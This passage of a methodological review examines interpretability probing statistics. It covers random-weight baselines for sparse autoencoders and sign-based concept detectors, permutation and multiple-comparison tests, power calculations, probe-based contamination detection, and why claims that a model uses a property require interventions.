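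| Control | New random vector at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per autoencoder. For each feature, they gave another language model texts that activated it and had the model write an explanation. They then gave the same model new examples with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to predict whether the feature activated on those tokens. They measured the model's performance as an AUC.

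In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. Scores rose with model size in every version except the control. The random networks did relatively badly at 70M but were closer to the trained model at 6.9B.

This is the best available hint that untrained models become harder to distinguish from trained ones as they grow, but it is a weak one. Heap and colleagues measured the variation between random seeds only for the 70M model. The dictionary also grew with the model, since it had 64 features per dimension. That makes 32,768 features at 70M and 262,144 at 6.9B. They suggest that larger dictionaries contain more specific features, which are easier to explain. However, a much smaller dictionary on Pythia-1B, with two features per dimension, got similar explanation scores. (That autoencoder also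 used fewer features at a time, so the comparison doesn't isolate dictionary size.)

The re-randomised versions, which kept the scale of the trained weights, were closer to the trained model than the step-0 version was, especially on some measures in the larger models.

Other researchers accepted the results but replied that the explanation method accounts for part of them. Many features of a random network respond to a single token, and these are the easiest features to explain. In the 6.9B model with random layers, for example, one feature responded to the word "small". Its explanation mentioned adjectives describing size, which was accurate enough to score well even though the network has no concept of size.

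Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In random networks, feature activity tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, activity became more spread out in later layers, and some features had both a wide spread and a good explanation. The average score did not show this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

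A narrowing gap suggests that researchers who rely on the average explanation score could more easily misinterpret a larger model. It doesn't show that a test's false positive rate increases, because the scores aren't p-values.

An autoencoder can also do well when some of its parts are random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. Probes limited to five features did 3–8% worse than they did with a fully trained autoencoder.

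### Three untrained models from different families

*The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) tested a concept detector on untrained versions of three language models. The detector uses only the sign of each activation value. For a concept such as animals, it takes a list of example tokens and looks for dimensions that are positive for those tokens and negative for most others, or the reverse. A useless dimension scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A concept counts as discoverable if at least one dimension scores 0.75 or more.

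| Model | Hidden size | Average score, trained | Average score, random weights | Discoverable concepts, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The largest model had the most false discoveries, 11 out of 175 (6.3%). That rate is close to the usual 5% only by coincidence, because 0.75 is a fixed cut-off and not the threshold of a significance test. When Nalagatla and colleagues scored random sets of 50 tokens on the trained models, the 95th percentile of the best dimension's score was only between 0.63 and 0.65. A concept could therefore be significant but score below 0.75, so Qwen and Gemma could have had significant results even though they had no false discoveries.

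Mistral's greater width is unlikely to explain its higher score. If each concept has 50 example tokens and every sign is a coin toss, the best of 2,560 dimensions typically scores about 0.629, and the best of 4,096 about 0.633. That difference is far smaller than the 0.07 gap between Mistral and the other two models.

Nalagatla and colleagues point to Mistral's smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They suggest that similarities between embeddings persist through the random layers, especially in Mistral. But if the embeddings are also random, "cat" and "dog" start out no more similar than "cat" and "seven".

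A smaller vocabulary could also raise the scores, because fewer words would be single tokens, leaving fewer examples per concept. With 28 examples instead of 50, the best of 4,096 dimensions with random signs would typically score about 0.68. With only 12, about two dimensions would have the same sign for all 12 by chance, enough for a score of around 0.75. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by giving every model the same number of examples.

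Each model had only one set of random weights, and the three differ in family, size and vocabulary, so the results can't separate the effects of these factors. They do suggest that a model's tokenizer can matter as much as its size.

### The missing experiment

Researchers can build untrained models in any shape, so they can vary depth and width separately. A reasonable experiment would use one tokenizer and test nine shapes, combining 6, 16 and 32 layers with hidden sizes of 768, 2,048 and 4,096. Repeating some of these with the designs and tokenizers of Pythia, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral would show whether model family affects false positives. Each network should use its family's standard initialisation, and a second set should adjust the scale of the initial weights for width.

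Every run needs new random weights, texts and labels, because runs that share texts or labels aren't independent even if their weights differ. The number of texts should stay the same across model sizes, for example 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. A second series could increase the training set in proportion to the hidden size, to separate the effect of width from that of having few examples per dimension.

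The table shows what theory and earlier experiments predict for several combinations of labels and tests.

| Labels | Test at the 5% level | Expected share of significant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each text | One layer, chosen in advance | About 5% at every size |
| Coin toss for each text | Any layer, uncorrected | Rises with depth, up to 81% for 32 layers |
| Coin toss for each text | Maximum-statistic permutation test | At most about 5% at every size |
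| Coin toss for each review, copied to its sentences | One layer, ignoring the reviews | Above 5%, effect of size unknown |
| Real part-of-speech tags | One layer, against guessing | Nearly 100% at every size |

The number of runs determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suppose the true false positive rate in one condition is 10% instead of 5%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation gives

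$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} + 0.842\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}}{0.10 - 0.05}\right)^2 \approx 149$$

so each condition needs about 150 independent runs. Exact binomial probabilities are slightly less favourable. With 150 runs, the power is about 75%, and with 170 runs it is about 81%.

Comparing two sizes takes more runs because both rates are uncertain. Detecting a difference between 5% at one size and 10% at another would take about 340 runs at each size, or 3,060 networks for all nine shapes. Testing for a steady trend across several sizes could take fewer.

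When a label applies to a whole review, the error rate depends partly on how much the random layers mix the review's words. Greater depth, greater width or a different initialisation could increase or reduce that mixing, and no existing result shows which would have the strongest effect.

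## Published practice: which baseline supports which claim

*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) includes the broadest survey of how researchers probe language models. To build a benchmark of linguistic ability, the team searched about 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023, mostly from the main conferences on language processing. They filtered for the words "probe" and "probing", which left 493 papers. After reading these and adding some well-known studies that used other terms, they had 274 papers that examined language models for linguistic properties.

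About 74% of the 274 studies trained a classifier on a model's activations, and another 20% had the model fill in missing words. Of all the studies, 51.8% investigated a particular property, 35.7% used probes to analyse something else, such as the effect of training data, and 12.5% examined the methods themselves. The studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models but left most combinations untested. Researchers tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, but they tested only 23% of the models on part-of-speech tagging, the most common task. A baseline score depends on both the task and the architecture, so most combinations had no earlier baseline to reuse.

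The review did not count baselines or significance tests, so it gives no estimate of how many studies used an untrained network. Waldis and colleagues report an average selectivity of 0.31 and an average compression of 1.9 on their own benchmark of 208 datasets. Compression is the length of a code that treats all labels as equally likely, divided by the description length. Neither number involves an untrained network, and unequal classes alone can raise compression. If 90% of the labels are positive, a probe that ignores the activations and learns only this proportion reaches a compression of about 2.1.

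Three recent studies show in more detail what particular baselines rule out. As individual cases, they do not indicate how common their methods are.

### Ten tests with the same p-value

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) tested whether language models represent a speaker's state of mind. The data were 636 short sentences in seven tiers, from "Collapse" to "Unity", each with a score from −5 to 5. Linear probes predicted these labels from five sets of activations. Four came from models that turn a sentence into a single vector, and the fifth from layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model. On held-out sentences, the probes explained 63% to 79% of the variation in the scores.

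Zhao ran two permutation tests on each set of activations, one for scores and one for tiers, and refitted the probe for each of 200 shuffles. In all ten tests, the probe did better with the real labels than with any shuffle, so every p-value was $1/201$, or 0.00498. This is the lowest possible value with 200 shuffles, so the p-values don't distinguish the weakest model from the strongest. All ten results would narrowly pass a Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold for ten tests at 0.005, but none could have passed with 198 shuffles.

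If the sentences are independent, these tests make a statistical false positive very unlikely. One weakness is that Zhao chose layer 24 in an earlier search, partly because the scores were easy to decode there, and the permutation test did not repeat that search. But choosing the best layer could hardly raise $R^2$ from around zero, its value for shuffled scores, to 0.78.

The permutation tests do not show where the information came from. Zhao partly addressed this with a baseline that uses only the words and word pairs in each sentence, weighted by how distinctive they are. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.44, and Zhao concludes that word statistics alone cannot explain the results. This rules out a probe that merely recognises words from its training sentences, but trained word embeddings could still be the main source, because they also help a probe with words it has never seen. A probe on averaged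 embeddings would test this.

Zhao did not test untrained copies either. The arbitrary word vectors in those copies would probably give a score closer to 0.44 than to 0.79, so training probably contributed here, but the study has no direct evidence of this.

### A minimum effect of five points

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, from July 2026, uses a simple probe that subtracts the average activations of ungrammatical sentences from those of grammatical ones and classifies new sentences along the resulting direction. The study fits this probe 100 times on random subsets of the data and another 100 times with shuffled labels. It counts a probe as successful if accuracy is at least five points higher on average with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, and the difference is significant after a Holm correction in a Welch t-test, which allows the two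 groups to have different variances.

The five-point minimum probably excludes more false positives than the t-test does. Suppose each run scores 400 held-out sentences and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.5^2}{100} + \frac{2.5^2}{100}} \approx 0.35$$

so before correction a difference of 0.7 points is already significant. But all the runs draw on the same 2,000 sentences. Accuracy on 2,000 independent sentences has a standard error of 1.1 points, so a difference of 0.7 could easily be an accident of those sentences. A difference of five points is about 4.5 such standard errors.

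The researchers also fitted probes to examples from linguistics papers and tested them on 67 separate datasets, so the probes could not succeed by memorising templates. The probes succeeded on 13.4% of the datasets for a model with 14 million parameters and on 94.0% for one with 14 billion. In another experiment, the researchers trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, so the probes were not simply detecting likely sentences.

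All 25 models in the study were trained, so the training null remains untested. A random network is unlikely to contain a single direction that separates many kinds of grammatical error, so an interpretive false positive is less likely here than with part-of-speech tags. A probe may still partly solve some datasets using sentence length or a few function words. Testing untrained copies of the models would directly check the study's conclusion that neural networks can learn distinctions of grammaticality from data. It would also show how much of the rise with model size depends on training.

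### A baseline that creates false positives

A language model's benchmark score is hard to trust if the model saw the questions during training, a problem called contamination. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to detect contamination with a probe that separates benchmark questions from similar texts the model never saw. Any difference in wording between the two sets also helps the probe. In WikiMIA, a test set whose seen and unseen texts come from different periods, a classifier using only surface features told them apart with about 86% accuracy.

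Braun requires two controls. The first uses random labels. The second is the best classifier that can be built from surface differences, using averaged word embeddings, short strings of characters, simple measures such as length, and statistics from a second language model.

The obvious test is whether the probe's best layer beats this surface classifier. Braun ran this test on simulated data in which the two sets differed only in surface features, so every rejection was a false positive. The activations had 96 dimensions. The table shows results at a nominal significance level of 5% for surface classifiers with different numbers of features.

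| Measure | 96 features | 400 features | 1,200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the surface classifier | 65.2% | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| False positives, no surface baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives, best layer's lead over the baseline | 3.0% | 53.0% | 98.8% |
| False positives, contrast between layers | 2.0% | 0% | 2.5% |

A classifier with more features is harder to fit to the same number of examples. As the baseline gained features, its accuracy fell, which made the probe seem better by comparison. A baseline is therefore fair only if it is about as easy to fit as a probe on the activations.

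The contrast in the last row avoids the problem by comparing layers with one another. It gives each layer's accuracy $A_\ell$ a weight $w_\ell$, and the weights add up to zero, so the baseline accuracy $B$ cancels:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell (A_\ell - B) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell$$

Surface information can also vary with depth, so Braun splits the unseen texts into two groups that differ in surface features, measures how well a probe separates them at each layer, and subtracts the resulting contrast.

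Braun then tested versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions 7 or 50 times. One of four tests gave $p = 0.0075$. But the subtracted estimate depended on how the unseen texts were split, and it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the permutation scores. When Braun included this variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745. The result also came from the model that had seen the questions 7 times, although 50 repetitions should leave a stronger trace.

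The final procedure is unlikely to misclassify a difference in wording as memorization, but it may miss real contamination, since it detected none even after 50 repetitions.

The ideal baseline for showing that these particular questions had a detectable effect on a model is another model trained in the same way without them. Untrained copies would not be sufficient, because a trained model may separate texts by topic or period better than a random network even if it never saw any of those texts.

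### Four claims and their baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the point that each null model is used to answer a different question. The table applies this point to four claims a probing paper might make.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Comparison | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The activations contain the property" | Activations and labels are unrelated (the chance null) | The same probe, refitted to shuffled labels | Held-out accuracy and its permutation p-value |
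| "Contextual layers add to the embeddings" | A probe does no better on the layer than on the embeddings | The same probe on the embeddings of the same texts | Paired difference in accuracy, with an interval from resampling texts |
| "Training put it there" | Random weights would give the same score (the training null) | Reinitialised copies of the network | The trained model's rank among the copies, and its lead over their average |
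| "The model uses it" | Changing the property in the activations affects the output no more than a control change | The same model after a change of equal size in another direction | Difference between the two effects on the model's output |

The tests in the first three rows still have to account for any search over layers and any grouping of the texts.

The second claim does not imply the third, because random layers can also add to the embeddings, as they did for supertags in Zhang and Bowman's experiment.

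### Why "uses" requires an intervention

A probe reads a layer's activations and has no contact with the layers that follow. Suppose two networks are identical up to layer 6 but differ afterwards. Let $F$ be everything the second network computes from the layer-6 activations $h$, and let $w$ be the direction that a probe reads. The second network ignores that direction if

$$F(h + aw) = F(h) \quad \text{for every number } a$$

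Two networks can have the same activations $h$ at layer 6 even though only one network's later layers use the information along $w$. Every probe of that layer then gets the same score on both networks, so more data or a better baseline can't reveal the difference. A researcher has to change $h$ and see whether the output changes.

Zhao removed the direction that best predicted the scores from the activations. For the Qwen model, the $R^2$ of a newly fitted probe then fell from 0.78 to 0.27, but it stayed at 0.78 when the removed direction had been fitted to shuffled labels. This is good evidence that much of the information lies along one direction. But Zhao measured the effect on another probe, not on the model's output, so the experiment does not test whether the model uses the direction.

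An intervention also rests on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers should state these, and they list three for probing: the property must be concentrated in a small part of the activations, the intervention must remove all of it, and the change in behaviour must reflect the property and not a side effect. The second can fail, as in Zhao's results for BGE, one of the sentence models, where $R^2$ was still 0.50 after the removal. If a model's behaviour stays the same after an incomplete removal like this, the model may be relying on what is left.

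The control change in the last row of the table guards against side effects. Lin and Liu describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which altering the apparently correct direction changed a model's behaviour as expected, but activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace had the same effect. Without the second result, the first would have seemed to prove that the model used that particular direction.

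### Reading one result

Suppose researchers choose a layer in advance and test a linear probe on 1,000 independent sentences with two equally common labels. The probe is 84% accurate on the trained model. Probes on 100 copies with entirely random weights average 79%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and none reaches 84%. A probe on the trained model's embeddings alone gets 78%, and probes fitted to shuffled labels average 50%.

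The standard error under guessing is 1.6 points, so 84% is more than 21 standard errors above chance. The chance null is clearly false.

The probe on the layer gets 60 more sentences right than the probe on the embeddings. The uncertainty in this difference depends on how often the two probes disagree. They disagree on at most $160 + 220 = 380$ sentences, which happens if they never miss the same one. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{380} \approx 19.5$ sentences, so even in this worst case the layer's lead is 3.1 standard errors.

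The trained model scores $(84 - 79)/1.5 = 3.3$ standard deviations above the average untrained copy. No copy matches it, so the reinitialisation test gives $p = 1/101 = 0.0099$. In a paired comparison with a copy that scores 79%, the trained model leads by at least 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain the difference either. The untrained copies still average 29 of the trained model's 34 points above chance.

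| Sentence in the paper | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A linear probe recovers the property from this layer with 84% accuracy." | Yes | Shuffled labels give 50% |
| "The probe does 6 points better on this layer than on the embeddings." | Yes | The paired difference is too large for chance |
| "Training raised the probe's accuracy by about 5 points." | Yes | None of 100 untrained copies reaches 84% |
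| "The 84% accuracy shows that the model learned the property." | No | Untrained copies average 79% |
| "The layers gained those 6 points through training." | No | Random layers on the same trained embeddings might add as much |
| "The model relies on the property." | No | Nobody changed the activations |

To support the fifth sentence, the researchers would need a second set of copies that keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers.

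The trained network may reach 84% in a different way from the random networks, as Hewitt and Liang argued about ELMo's second layer, so it would also be wrong to write that training accounts for only 5 points of what the model represents.

If the trained model had scored slightly lower, at 81%, the paper could not claim that training had raised the score. The model would be only 1.3 standard deviations above the average copy, and about 9% of copies would do at least as well if their scores were normally distributed. The first sentence would still be true with the new number.

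### Lighter requirements for exploratory work

A lower standard of evidence may be reasonable for exploratory work. Researchers looking for a promising property or layer may try hundreds of probes, and a strict correction could hide real effects in a small dataset. A false lead does little harm if a proper test follows. Using a hundred untrained copies also requires a hundred extra passes over the texts, which takes a lot of compute for a large model.

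The argument about computing time is weaker for shuffled labels. Braun uses ridge regression because its predictions can be written as $\hat{u} = \Pi y$, where the matrix $\Pi$ depends on the activations but not on the labels $y$. Each refit to shuffled labels therefore takes only one multiplication by $\Pi$. With 1,000 texts in each set and 2,048 dimensions, preparing the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds. Braun estimates that refitting the probe from scratch each time would have taken 1.9 hours.

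A few untrained copies also provide much of the protection against an interpretive false positive. Three copies can't give a p-value below 0.25, but in the example above their average would usually fall within two points of 79%, which is close enough to show that most of the 84% doesn't depend on training.

The main risk is that researchers report exploratory results as if they were confirmatory. In an exploratory study, they can report that a property is decodable, that probes did nearly as well on untrained copies, and how many layers and tasks they tried. To claim that training produced the property, they should settle on the layer and probe first, then collect new texts and run the full set of copies on them.
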